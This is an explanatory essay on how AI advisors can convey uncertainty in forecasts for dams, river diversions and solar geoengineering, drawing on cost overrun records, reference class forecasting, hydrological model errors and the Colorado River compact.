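# How AI Advisors Should Communicate Uncertainty About Irreversible Megaprojects

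## How a forecast becomes the case for a dam, a diversion or a climate intervention

Dams, river diversions and large land-use programs alter a landscape for generations, and governments approve them based on forecasts of cost, water flow and demand. Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight into space, would depend on forecasts even more, because nobody has done it at scale. Most of these projects are megaprojects. Groom and Armendariz (2021), in *Managing Megaprojects*, cite an unofficial threshold of $1 billion for the term and count dams among the standard examples. They also note that public investments rarely come in smaller sizes, so the decision is often all or nothing.

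The ministry, agency or company that proposes a project (the sponsor) seeks approval from a regulator, lender, court or legislature (the approving body). Either side may now consult an AI advisor, which here means any AI system, usually built around a language model, that prepares forecasts, appraisals or advice for the people who decide.

### From need to financing

Two unbuilt projects in California show how this happens. Sites Reservoir would store wet-season water from the Sacramento River in a valley to the west. The Delta tunnel would carry the river's water 45 miles around the delta's farmland and marshes, at a cost of $20 billion (Becker, *Will California ever build the Delta tunnel?*, 2026).

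A project's sponsor writes its statement of need. The California Department of Water Resources, which sponsors the tunnel, warns in *Delta Conveyance Project* (2026) that its main canal system could become as much as 23% less reliable by 2045. The department also calculates that the tunnel would have captured more than 2.6 million acre-feet over the past five years. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic meters.) The yearly figures range from 110,000 acre-feet in 2022 to 956,000 in 2025, so the result depends a good deal on which years are included. Brown (2026), director of the Sites Project Authority, which sponsors the Sites reservoir, makes a similar argument in *Sites Reservoir Project Update*. The reservoir would have diverted 1.54 million acre-feet in 2023 and 2024, or 103% of its capacity. Although these estimates cover past years, they are model results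 for projects that have not been built.

By this stage the sponsor has often chosen a solution. Groom and Armendariz list such early commitment, frequently by politicians, among the most common problems of megaprojects, because the alternatives then get little attention.

The sponsor's engineers and consultants prepare the design and the cost estimates. In the August draft of the Sites Project Authority's *Sites Project Baseline Report* (2026), staff put the cost at $7.5 billion in 2024 dollars, with the design about 30% complete. The draft also contains a "management" estimate of $6.6 billion and a forecast of $9.9 billion for working out annual costs, so an advisor who quotes "the cost of Sites" has to say which figure they mean. The $7.5 billion includes contingencies, but not prolonged outside delays or major changes of scope. According to the Miami Herald, the authority had earlier raised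 its cost estimate from $4.5 billion to between $6.2 billion and $6.8 billion, which officials attributed to inflation in construction materials.

Forecasts of output were even less settled. The August draft listed average yearly diversions and releases as "TBD" because the state had not yet set the terms of the water right. Staff had promised updated yields for the September board meeting but asked the participating agencies to say before that meeting what share they planned to recommend. A reservoir's deliveries depend on the permit as well as on rain and the river, so the regulator partly controls the benefit that the sponsor is forecasting.

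Groom and Armendariz give two reasons why sponsors' numbers tend to err in the project's favor. One is optimism bias, where planners sincerely assume the best and play down the risks. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where planners deliberately skew the figures to get the project into the budget, knowing that more money is easy to get once it is there.

Analysts then combine the forecasts in a benefit-cost analysis. Because a dollar in the distant future counts for less than a dollar today, they discount each year's benefits and costs. Net present value is the sum of what remains:

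NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. For a structure meant to last a century, the choice of r greatly affects the result. A benefit of $100 million that arrives in 50 years is worth about $23 million today at a rate of 3%, and about $3.4 million at 7%. The benefit-cost ratio divides discounted benefits by discounted costs, so a ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs.

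The Flood Control Act of 1936 requires that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue," exceed its costs, as Carter and Normand explain in *Process for U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) Projects* (2024). A project can therefore pass this test even if the people who lose their land gain nothing from it. The Corps, which operates more than 700 federal dams, usually runs the analysis for its own projects.

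The consultancy Berkeley Research Group did the benefit-cost analysis for the Delta tunnel. A presentation to the Delta Stewardship Council (2024), a state agency that oversees plans for the delta, gave the result on one slide as a ratio of 2.20, with the gloss "Every $1 spent = $2.20 gained" and no range. Woolley (2024), in a public comment letter, called the analysis deeply flawed and cited a review by Jeffrey Michael of the University of the Pacific, who had found it inflated. ECOnorthwest (2025), another consultancy, examined the analysis to inform testimony for an opponent of the tunnel. Neither the sponsor's slide nor the report for an opponent gives officials a disinterested second opinion.

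Environmental review usually runs alongside the economic analysis. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must consider the significant environmental effects of its action and inform the public before it makes a final decision, but it need not choose the least harmful option. Carter and Normand note that the Corps often combines its feasibility report and NEPA review in a single document, so one flow forecast can support both. Opponents can challenge the quality of a review in court. Friends of the River and allied groups sued over the Sites Reservoir review in 2023 under California's own review law and lost, according to Hennessy's *California approves water right for Sites Reservoir, with construction planned soon* (2026).

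Congress, the administration and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers share responsibility for approving a large American water project. In *Water Resources Project Delivery*, the Corps divides its process into 20 steps. Congress acts at five of them, twice to authorize work and three times to provide money. In between, the Corps' chief signs a recommendation and the administration reviews it. Carter and Normand add that since the mid-1990s Congress has authorized many projects before that review was complete.

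California's State Water Resources Control Board made the decisive ruling on Sites, granting the water right on November 4, 2026, after a nine-hour meeting. The governor appoints the board's members and, according to Brown's update, was among the officials who asked it for changes to the draft permit similar to those the sponsor wanted. This does not prove the decision wrong, but it does mean the board was not far removed from the project's supporters. Approval has been harder to get for the tunnel. In April the Delta Stewardship Council voted six to one to send back only two of the opponents' many objections, but the water board has yet to rule on the tunnel's water rights, and Sacramento County's *Delta Conveyance Project* reports 40 formal protests in that proceeding.

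The United Kingdom concentrated decision-making power more. Groom and Armendariz describe a review group, with chairs from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, that could approve projects with a whole-life cost above £1 billion, attach conditions to them or halt them.

Approval does not guarantee funding. Congress funds only some of the Corps projects it authorizes. Sites depends on water agencies to pay for a share of the storage and on state funds for its public benefits. In *Sites Project Supplemental Funding Determination* (2026), the California Water Commission valued those benefits at $1.36 billion, about $269 million above its earlier determination. The Commission applied an index of construction costs and added an emergency-response benefit, so part of the increase reflects higher construction costs rather than more water.

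The department sponsoring the tunnel has struggled in court over its bonds. The DCA (2026), the authority that designs the tunnel, reported that the California Supreme Court had declined to review an appeal ruling on them, but the department still plans to issue bonds. Becker writes that local water agencies have yet to decide whether the tunnel's water is worth the price. If they decline, the tunnel will not go ahead, even with a permit.

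Solar geoengineering has no comparable chain. No treaty gives one body the power to license it for the whole planet, so whichever government is ready to act could approve and finance it. The forecasting work would still be similar, with a statement of need, a design that specifies how much sunlight to reflect and where, a prediction of the climate's response, and an attempt to weigh gains in some countries against losses in others.

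### Where AI enters

Some AI systems produce the forecasts themselves. A machine-learning model can learn to predict river flow from past records, or it can learn to imitate a slow physical simulation and produce similar results in far less time. Modelers call the second kind an emulator. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) draws on more than 8,500 publications and treats predictive modeling as one of three main uses of AI in sustainability research. One of its cases, ClimateIQ, gives communities very local data on climate threats. The report's enthusiasm warrants slight caution, since Google DeepMind helped fund the work and employs two of the contributors.

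Other AI systems draft environmental impact statements. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI tested AI agents on 102 drafting tasks from real statements. The laboratory found the results promising, but the agents' work still needed human oversight. The Department of Energy estimates that the agents save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time.

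Officials who approve projects also use AI assistants. The same laboratory built SearchNEPA, which lets federal reviewers search more than 140,000 documents from past reviews by asking plain-language questions. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal telecommunications agency is spending $2.8 million on AI to help decide whether a project needs a short assessment or a full impact statement, which determines how closely the project is examined. Graham reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026) that the nuclear regulator's deputy chief AI officer credits AI with shortening license reviews. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the Interior Department wants more AI in its decisions but with a "human in the loop."

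The laboratory now also plans search tools for the companies that apply for permits. That is convenient, but if the sponsor and the regulator consult the same system, the regulator may miss an error in it that the review should have caught.

### Kinds of doubt, and two ways to be wrong

Suppose an advisor gives a dam a 70% chance of finishing on budget. The figure is useful only if the advisor is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the events to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. One dam cannot show whether the advisor is calibrated, because it either finishes on budget or does not, and the outcome is known only years after the decision.

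Some questions do not allow even that much. RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines deep uncertainty as a state in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on one or more of these:

- the right model of how the system works;
- the probabilities of the key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Hydrologists studying a river may disagree about whether the last century of flow is any guide to the next. Even if they agree on a model, they may give different odds of drought. A farmer and a salmon fisher who accept the same model and the same odds may still want different things from the river's water. RAND contrasts planning for such conditions with "predict-then-act" methods, in which the decision depends on a single prediction.

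An irreversible step is an action whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at great cost or over a very long time. It need not coincide with the approval. By June 2026, months before the water right, the Sites authority had bought about 2,200 acres, some 15% of its land purchases, and it could resell them. Construction would be harder to reverse. CBS News, in *California water board clears final hurdle for Sites Reservoir construction to begin*, says it could start in summer 2027 and last about seven years. Groom and Armendariz observe that once a megaproject is under way, cancellation is rarely an option because of the money already spent. Sites could still be stopped at one late point, because its bylaws let two or more board representatives who together hold over 15% of the weighted vote block the contract that takes construction commitments past $500 million.

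An approving body can accept a project it should have refused or refuse one it should have accepted. Both errors cost money and can lead to deaths or lost livelihoods, but wrongful refusals are harder to see. Auditors can examine the accounts of a bad dam, while people will probably blame the weather for shortages or floods that an unbuilt dam would have prevented. Groom and Armendariz say that weak public investment systems both select the wrong projects and dismiss better ones. They also report that South Korea's strict preliminary assessment found only 64% of major projects feasible. A serious screen therefore turns many projects down, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those refusals were mistakes. An AI advisor that recommends waiting whenever there is doubt will help to prevent good dams as well as bad ones.

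### An invented dam

In a hypothetical example, a dam's sponsor estimates that it will cost $2.0 billion. The present value of its benefits is $4.0 billion if the river stays wet and $1.6 billion if it turns dry. The sponsor assumes the two outcomes are equally likely, though nobody has measured the odds, and reports the average benefit of $2.8 billion.

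## Correcting cost and benefit estimates with the record of past projects

The sponsor of the hypothetical dam expects a net gain of $0.8 billion, from $2.8 billion in benefits and $2.0 billion in costs. An AI advisor could check the cost by going through the design item by item, but it would rely on the sponsor's drawings and probably miss whatever the sponsor's engineers missed. It could instead look at how far other dams went over budget. Planners call this taking the outside view, and the usual way to do it is reference class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the groundwork for this method in 1979, and the megaproject researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues put it into working form in the 2000s.

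### How the correction works

The forecaster takes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar projects that are already finished.
2. Work out how the outcome of interest varied across that class. For cost this is the overrun: actual cost minus the cost estimated at approval, as a share of that estimate, without inflation.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution and adjust its estimate.

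*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes 172 finished roads, of which 40% overran their cost estimates by no more than 10% and 80% by no more than 32%. A planner who will accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, which is called an uplift. A planner who wants more certainty needs a larger uplift.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this correction moves the sponsor's best guess toward the average for similar past projects and widens the sponsor's range to the range seen in those projects. Officials need the wider range because sponsors often give them a single figure, such as the Delta tunnel's benefit-cost ratio of 2.20.

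*Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) blames low estimates on the same two causes as Groom and Armendariz, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, which it calls delusion and deception. Planners become too optimistic because they reason from the details of their own project and already have a plan for every problem they know about. At Itumbiara in Brazil, planners knew the rock was weak and wrote that a 20% contingency would be ample. Dealing with the rock cost 96% of the base estimate. Ansar and colleagues think optimism and deception usually work together and are hard to tell apart.

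An advisor does not have to distinguish optimism from deception, because past overruns reflect both. But the correction is weaker against deception, because a sponsor who expects a standard uplift can start from a lower estimate or argue for a reference class with smaller overruns. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice of class as "both art and science," which leaves room for such arguments. Forecasters begin by assuming that the project will do no better or worse than its predecessors, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments from there. Those adjustments can easily bring optimism back, so an advisor should show the result before and after them.

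Some projects have no usable reference class of past projects. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that choosing a class is harder for new technologies, though most large infrastructure uses familiar ones. For solar geoengineering, an advisor could perhaps use the record of past aircraft programs to correct the estimated cost of the planes. It could not correct the predicted climate response this way, because no solar geoengineering program has been completed.

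### The record for dams

Ansar and colleagues were the first to apply the method to large dams, which they define as dams with walls higher than 15 meters. They studied 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. Their cost figures leave out inflation, debt payments and later environmental repairs.

Three out of four dams in the study went over budget. The mean overrun was 96% and the median 27%. Costs more than doubled for two dams in ten and more than tripled for one in ten. The typical forecast benefit-cost ratio was 1.4, so a 40% overrun would use up the whole expected gain. Nearly half the dams went over by at least that much. Eight in ten also finished late, and cost estimates showed no sign of improving over seven decades.

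They derived an uplift of 99% from this record, which is meant to give 80% certainty that a dam will stay within its corrected budget. For the invented dam, that raises the budget from $2.0 billion to $3.98 billion. A planner willing to accept a 50% chance of going over budget would add only 26%, while one who also wanted cover against unexpected inflation would add 176%. Only comparing many such forecasts with later outcomes could show whether the 80% figure is accurate.

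Ansar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts cost overruns from planned construction time and the host country's long-run inflation rate. Each extra year of planned construction adds about five or six percentage points to the overrun. They applied the model to Pakistan's Diamer-Bhasha dam, which had a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.43. It predicted an overrun of 44%, compared with 16% for a dam of the same dimensions in the United States. The uplift based on the general record was 99%. They declared the dam a "non-starter" on this basis, but the 44% correction lowers the ratio to 0.99, just below break-even. The 99% correction lowers it to 0.72.

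Other researchers have found smaller overruns. Sovacool and Ryu (2025) studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found that the average project cost 40% more than planned, as Hurley reports for Boston University. Hydropower projects cost 36.7% more than planned on average.

*Cost and schedule overruns in large hydropower dams* (Plummer Braeckman, Disselhoff and Kirchherr, 2019) combines new data with earlier studies, giving 184 cost records. The mean overrun was 46% for dams started before 2000 and 33% for later ones (34% in the paper's tables). This is weak evidence of progress, because the difference was not statistically significant and the median hardly changed, from 25% to 24%. The later group also includes only dams both started and finished between 2000 and 2015, so it leaves out any dam that ran into serious trouble and was still unfinished in 2015, whose overrun might have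 been large.

Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams (2021), in *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group*, examined 57 dams built only for power. The mean cost overrun was 24%, or 31.4% when larger dams are given more weight. It fell from 47% among dams completed by 1987 to about 11% among those completed from 1998 on. Meanwhile, the World Bank shifted away from storage dams, which made up 14 of the 21 earliest dams but only 6 of the 16 latest. An advisor that applied the recent figure to a large storage dam would mostly be comparing it with dams that have no storage.

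These records measure slightly different things. Ansar and colleagues start from the budget at the decision to build. Plummer Braeckman and colleagues tried to use the last estimate before construction, which should be more accurate, but they did not remove inflation. The World Bank figures compare actual costs with estimates that already included a contingency of about 10%. *Evaluation of the Economic Performance of Hydropower Developments* (Jenkins, Baurzhan and Olasehinde-Williams, 2018), an earlier version of the study, states that these figures also leave out the cost of change orders, the revisions made when a project is redesigned. An advisor therefore has to know what the sponsor's figure includes. If it already includes a generous contingency, adding a full uplift may count the same risk twice.

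### What the choice of class does to the invented dam

The invented dam breaks even when its cost has risen to equal its benefits:

Break-even overrun = B / C − 1 = 2.8 / 2.0 − 1 = 40%

Here B is the present value of the benefits and C is the present value of the estimated cost. The table applies several cost overruns from past projects to C and keeps the sponsor's forecast of the benefits.

| Record used | Overrun | Net value of the invented dam |
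|---|---|---|
| None (sponsor's estimate) | 0% | +$0.80 billion |
| World Bank dams completed 1998–2015, Baurzhan and colleagues | 10.5% | +$0.59 billion |
| Median of 245 dams, Ansar and colleagues | 27% | +$0.26 billion |
| All 57 World Bank dams, weighted by size, Baurzhan and colleagues | 31.4% | +$0.17 billion |
| Mean of dams started after 2000, Plummer Braeckman and colleagues | 33% | +$0.14 billion |
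| Mean for hydropower, Sovacool and Ryu | 36.7% | +$0.07 billion |
| Mean of dams started before 2000, Plummer Braeckman and colleagues | 46% | −$0.12 billion |
| Mean of 245 dams, Ansar and colleagues | 96% | −$1.12 billion |

Every correction lowers the sponsor's $0.8 billion estimate, but whether the dam is expected to gain or lose money depends on which record the advisor uses. An honest advisor could defend several of these rows.

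Using a narrower reference class can change the result just as much. Cost overruns averaged 11% for the dams in North America and 104% for those elsewhere, which would give the invented dam a gain of $0.58 billion or a loss of $1.28 billion. Ansar and colleagues found that the regional difference was no longer significant after accounting for other factors, such as scale. They also note that North American firms advised on three out of four dams in the set, and suspect that planners elsewhere relied too much on American experience. An AI advisor that has learned mostly from American documents might make the same mistake. In the World Bank data, dams below 100 megawatts overran by about 10% and those of 700 to 1,499 megawatts by 43%, so the choice of size class alone can determine whether the invented dam shows a gain or a loss.

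### Why the median and the mean disagree

The median and mean overruns of the same 245 dams also give opposite signs. Half the dams overran by less than the median of 27%, so the median is the right figure for an official who asks what budget the dam has an even chance of meeting. It doesn't measure how far the other half overran.

A benefit-cost analysis needs the expected cost. Each extra dollar of cost takes a dollar off the net value, so the expected net value depends on the mean overrun:

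Expected net value = B − C × (1 + mean overrun)

Suppose a lender finances ten dams like the invented one. Nine have cost overruns of 27% and one has an overrun of 700%, so the median overrun is 27% and the mean is about 94%. Nine of the dams return more than they cost, but the ten together cost $38.9 billion and return $28 billion, even though a lender who relied on the median would have expected a profit.

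Ansar and colleagues' data have this shape. The mean cost overrun was 96%, and eight in ten dams had overruns of 99% or less, so most dams did better than the average. If the invented dam follows this record, it has a slightly better than even chance of covering its costs but an expected loss of $1.12 billion. Officials should hear both facts. A large country that builds many dams can judge by the average, but a small country that builds only one also needs to know whether it could withstand the worst tenth of outcomes.

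### The industry's objections

Dam engineers and some academics rejected the Oxford findings. In Water Power Magazine, a trade journal, the civil engineer Brian Sadden wrote that it was an error to use the mean cost overrun for much more than showing how long the distribution's tail is. He is wrong about benefit-cost analysis, which needs a mean, but he has a point that this one is fragile. One unnamed dam in the set overran by about 5,000%, and excluding it lowers the mean by some 20 percentage points, to about 76%.

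Adama Nombre, then president of the International Commission on Large Dams, suspected in the same journal that 20 to 25 dams with overruns averaging about 500% had produced the high average. This would fit the finding that costs more than tripled for one dam in ten. Without those dams, the average overrun would still be between 50% and 60%, enough to push the invented dam's costs above its benefits. Unless their figures are wrong, they should stay in the sample, because a forecast has to allow for extreme overruns that have happened.

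It is hard to say whether the figures are wrong, because the team has not published its data. Tom O'Rourke, an engineering professor at Cornell, told ENR, a construction magazine, that withholding data after making such claims was "unusual and questionable." Ansar replied that the team still needed the database for future studies. This is a serious weakness, because an AI advisor can quote the 96% but cannot recalculate it, drop the doubtful dams or pick out the dams most like the one it is assessing. The published averages allow a partial check. The dams had an average estimated cost of $700 million and an average actual cost of $1.46 billion, so together they cost about 109% more than planned. The high mean therefore does not come only from small dams with extreme percentage overruns.

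Nombre also complained that a sample of 245 dams misrepresents the world's 50,000. The sample's size is less of a problem than how the dams were selected. Ansar says the team included every dam with reliable data, and those are probably the dams whose lenders or agencies kept good records. Nobody knows whether the other dams did better or worse.

The industry's best argument is that conventional analyses usually leave out a dam's later benefits. Julian Kirchherr, one of Plummer Braeckman's co-authors, told ENR that a dam's viability depends on benefits as well as costs, and that these analyses usually stop after 25 years although some dams work for a century. The size of the omission depends on the discount rate. If a dam yields the same benefit every year for 100 years, stopping at year 25 leaves out 45% of the present value at a rate of 3%, but only 18% at 7%. Before accepting the argument,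 an advisor should check how many years of benefits the sponsor counted, since the estimate may already cover the whole century.

Ansar and colleagues reply that benefits also tend to fall short of forecasts. They cite the World Commission on Dams, which found that hydropower dams generated on average 80% of their target in the first year of operation. If the invented dam delivered only 80% of its forecast benefits throughout its life, it would break even at a cost overrun of 12%. However, first-year output may understate later output, because a new reservoir may still be filling.

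### Whether the correction blocks good dams

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, asked what would have happened if the World Bank had applied the method to the 57 dams. The correction would have stopped some dams that lost money, but it would also have led the Bank to reject dams that turned out to be worthwhile, and the benefits lost would have been larger than the losses avoided. Errors in the dams' forecast net value were strongly related to errors in the benefit forecasts and only weakly related to errors in the cost forecasts.

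*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) gives forecasts and results for individual dams that show how this can happen. China's Ertan dam had forecast benefits of $3.4 billion and forecast costs of $1.8 billion, a ratio of 1.91. A 99% uplift to the cost forecast would have lowered the ratio to 0.96, and an approving body that applied it mechanically would have refused the dam. Ertan's costs overran by 13%, and it produced a net gain of $2.8 billion. The dam would still have passed with a 27% uplift, so in this case the harm would have come from the size of the uplift.

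A smaller uplift would not have rescued Yantan, also in China. Its forecast ratio was only 1.19, and its costs rose by 82%. It still gained $1.2 billion, because the estimated benefits were almost four times the forecast. Even Itumbiara, the warning example with the weak rock, appears here as a success, with an overrun of 51% and a net gain of $2.4 billion. (The two teams' cost figures for it differ, perhaps because they started from different estimates.)

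Of the 43 dams in this comparison, 23 overran by more than 10%. Fourteen of these still gained a total of $11.3 billion, while the other nine lost $2.3 billion. One dam, Guavio in Colombia, accounted for about three-quarters of the losses. So the average result for these dams also depends heavily on a few cases.

The size of these benefits is doubtful. The researchers value a dam's electricity at what it would have cost to produce with fossil fuels. The 2021 study of the 57 dams uses the output predicted at appraisal, with only the timing changed for late openings, so its estimates would not reflect a dam generating less than promised. Much of the measured gain therefore depends on fuel prices, which the dams' planners did not control and could easily have overestimated instead. The 2023 comparison works backward from the Bank's predicted rates of return to get the forecast benefits but calculates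 the actual benefits from fossil-fuel costs, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the difference in method.

The studies also leave out some costs to other people. The 2018 version, supported by a World Bank contract, makes no adjustment for social and environmental harm beyond the compensation already in the project budgets. But the studies also omit benefits such as flood control and irrigation, so the omissions bias the results in both directions.

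The 57 dams had also passed the World Bank's appraisal. A correction designed for badly inflated estimates will do more damage when a lender has already rejected the worst projects. A ministry that screens projects less strictly might benefit more from the same correction.

It is therefore risky to use the 99% uplift as a test of whether a dam is worth building. The uplift is meant to set a budget that will probably be enough, and a dam can be worth building even if its benefits would not cover a cost that high. A dam can also be a bad investment when its sponsor's uncorrected figures look good. Jenkins does not reject the method, and Awojobi and Jenkins (2016) used it to link contingencies to the risk of overruns, with Uganda's Bujagali dam as the example.

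The World Bank evidence shows that correcting costs alone is not enough. The invented dam has benefits of $4.0 billion if the river stays wet, so it could run 100% over budget without losing money. If the river turns dry, the benefits fall to $1.6 billion and the dam loses $0.4 billion even if it is built on budget. An advisor should look for a record of how past flow, demand and price forecasts turned out, and say so if it finds none, because correcting only the costs gives the false impression that the benefits have been checked too.

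### What the advisor should disclose

An AI advisor can calculate the result under many reference classes within seconds, so it should rarely report only one. It should choose its main class before it sees the results, because otherwise it might pick the class with the most favorable result. Its report should name the main class and the classes it rejected, explain the choice, and give the project's net value under each class.

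For the invented dam, the advisor might choose the 184 records combined by Plummer Braeckman and colleagues, which cover several continents and are available on request. The mean overrun of 43% gives a loss of about $0.06 billion, while the median of 25% gives a gain of $0.30 billion. The advisor should describe the dam as roughly break-even, and add that the overruns include inflation and so probably make it look somewhat worse than it is.

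It could then explain that it rejected the 245 Oxford dams as the main class because outsiders cannot check the data, and that using them would have produced an expected loss of $1.12 billion. It could reject the recent World Bank dams because most of them store no water, and report that using them would have produced an expected gain of $0.59 billion. If the sponsor prefers the World Bank dams, it can argue that its own dam resembles them, and the approving body can see that $0.65 billion depends on that argument.

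## When physical and machine-learning models predict beyond their data

The hypothetical dam pays off only if the river stays wet, so estimating its value requires a forecast of river flow. That forecast usually comes from a model that matches past flow well. Such a model can still fail, because a dam commits its owners for decades, and conditions in that time may differ from any in the record. Modelers call prediction under such conditions extrapolation.

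Warming changes how much rain falls, how much of it evaporates and when the snow melts. The project also changes the river, because water evaporates from reservoirs and diversions remove it. No past record covers the river with the new dam in place.

### What a good score can hide

Hydrologists commonly grade a river model by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares its errors with those of someone who always predicts the average flow:

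NSE = 1 − Σ (observed flow − modeled flow)² / Σ (observed flow − average observed flow)²

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple models to the same artificial flow record. One conserves water, while the other loses 15% of its incoming water to a sink that its output doesn't show. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the first model scored 0.97 and the second 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. Fitting can hide the leak because the rest of the model adjusts to make up for it, but that adjustment may stop working once the climate changes.

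Forty years of daily data covers fewer of a river basin's possible conditions than the length of the record suggests. If six quantities that describe the basin, such as rain, temperature and soil water, each have ten levels, there are a million combinations. Li and colleagues calculate that the record's 14,610 days can cover at most 1.5% of them. The real gap is smaller, because many of those combinations never occur in nature.

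The same team ran 32 models on artificial weather and checked whether they obeyed physical laws. In one test, the team withdrew 380 millimeters of water from the basin over ten years. Of the 27 models the team could score, 20 showed no change in any part of their water budget. An advisor that used one of those 20 models to assess a diversion would produce a forecast that ignored the diverted water.

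A simple model shows where errors can enter. Suppose it predicts yearly flow (Q) as a fixed share (c) of rainfall (P):

Q = c × P

If the rain gauges miss mountain snow, P is wrong, which is an input error. If the modelers estimated c from a few unusual years, they have made a parameter error. The model also has a structural error, because the true share rises when the soil is soaked and falls in hot years, so no single value of c is right for every year. Better gauges and longer records reduce the input and parameter errors but not the structural error. If a sponsor computes an uncertainty range by varying only P and c, the range omits the structural error and narrows as data accumulate.

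Officials may take comfort when several models agree. How much comfort they should take depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n models each have a typical error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten models are each typically off by 20% and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 18%, and adding a thousand more models would barely improve it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI weather models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. When models agree, an advisor should therefore tell officials how many separate datasets and assumptions the models rely on. This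 matters even more for solar geoengineering, because nobody can check the models against a completed program.

### The Colorado River

In 1922 seven American states agreed on how to share the Colorado River. Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact* explains that they divided the basin at Lee Ferry in Arizona and allowed each half 7.5 million acre-feet a year. According to Courthouse News, their commission used an estimate of the river's annual flow based on measurements near Yuma, hundreds of miles downstream. The estimate was 16.4 million acre-feet, which seemed to leave 1.4 million acre-feet a year unallocated.

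Some estimates were even higher. Delph Carpenter, who negotiated for Colorado, put the flow at Lee Ferry at 17.5 million, according to slides from the University of Colorado Boulder. In 1923, Arthur Powell Davis calculated 18.1 million for the years 1903 to 1920 (Colorado River District presentation, 2021).

Hydrologists who used longer records estimated a lower flow for the Colorado River. In 1916, Eugene Clyde LaRue of the U.S. Geological Survey had estimated 15.0 million acre-feet a year, which would have left nothing for Mexico or evaporation. His colleague Herman Stabler used water levels recorded since 1878 at a railroad bridge in Yuma and estimated 14.3 million. In 1925, LaRue extended the record back to 1875 by using the Great Salt Lake as a stand-in for missing measurements, and corrected for the water people were taking upstream.

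Eric Kuhn and John Fleck, who wrote a book on the episode, argue in The Revelator that the decision-makers had evidence of a much smaller river and chose not to use it. A larger river was probably easier to divide. Their criticism applies slightly less to the negotiators, because only LaRue's first estimate came before the agreement. Congress had less excuse, because it could have read all of these studies by the time it approved the compact in 1928. It had also appointed a board of engineers under William Sibert to review the plans. Inkstain's *From “The Great Mistake” to “Science Be Dammed”* (2019) reports that, after the board counted evaporation and Mexico's share, any realistic estimate left too little water.

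A standard error bar would not have prevented the mistake. If yearly flow typically varies by 4 million acre-feet around its average, 18 independent years determine the average to within about 1.96 × 4/√18, or 1.8 million. Around Davis's figure, that gives a range of roughly 16.2 to 20 million, which excludes both LaRue's and Stabler's estimates. But the calculation assumes that the 18 years were a fair sample of the river's flow. They were not, because tree rings, which are wider in wet years, show that the early twentieth century was one of the wettest periods in the basin for several centuries.

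Cronkite News puts the Colorado River's current flow at 14.8 million acre-feet a year, and other recent estimates are nearer 13 million. The two basins' shares and the 1.5 million promised to Mexico in a 1944 treaty total 16.5 million.

Later planners were more careful. Miltenberger (2026) describes how the drought of 1931 to 1940 shaped the reservoirs that Congress authorized in 1956. The reservoirs were meant to let the upper states use their full share of the water and still send 75 million acre-feet downstream over ten equally dry years. That drought was a much better test than an average, but it still came from the record, and a longer or hotter one could be worse.

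A flow forecast as wrong as the 16.4 million figure would lower the invented dam's average benefit from $2.8 billion to $2.53 billion if the true flow is 14.8 million, or to $2.22 billion if it is 13 million, assuming benefits fall in proportion to flow. The sponsor's expected gain would shrink from $0.8 billion to $0.53 billion or $0.22 billion. The loss could be larger, because people with older water rights take their full share first in much of the American West.

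### The map of where trees could grow

Machine learning can produce the same kind of error in a less obvious place. In July 2019, Jean-Francois Bastin and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich, published *The global tree restoration potential* in *Science*. They judged tree cover from satellite images of protected areas, where people have disturbed the land less, and trained a model to predict that cover from soil and climate. They applied the model to the rest of the world's land, subtracted existing trees, farmland and cities, and multiplied the remaining area by an amount of carbon per hectare.

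Lang (2019), a critic of forest carbon schemes, quotes the finding of *The global tree restoration potential* that there was room for 0.9 billion more hectares of canopy, which could store 205 gigatonnes of carbon, or about 228 tonnes per hectare. The paper called this "our most effective climate change solution to date." Veldman, Aleman and colleagues (2019) noted in *Comment on “The global tree restoration potential”* that 205 gigatonnes equals 20 years of fossil fuel emissions at the current rate.

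They concluded that the estimate was about five times too large, which would leave roughly 41 gigatonnes. Veldman and colleagues gave three reasons:

- It inflated the gain in soil carbon. Soil under grass already holds carbon, so only the increase counts.
- It did not exclude high latitudes and mountains, where trees can warm the climate because they are darker than snow.
- It treated planting trees on savannas, grasslands and shrublands as restoration, although many of these places were never forests.

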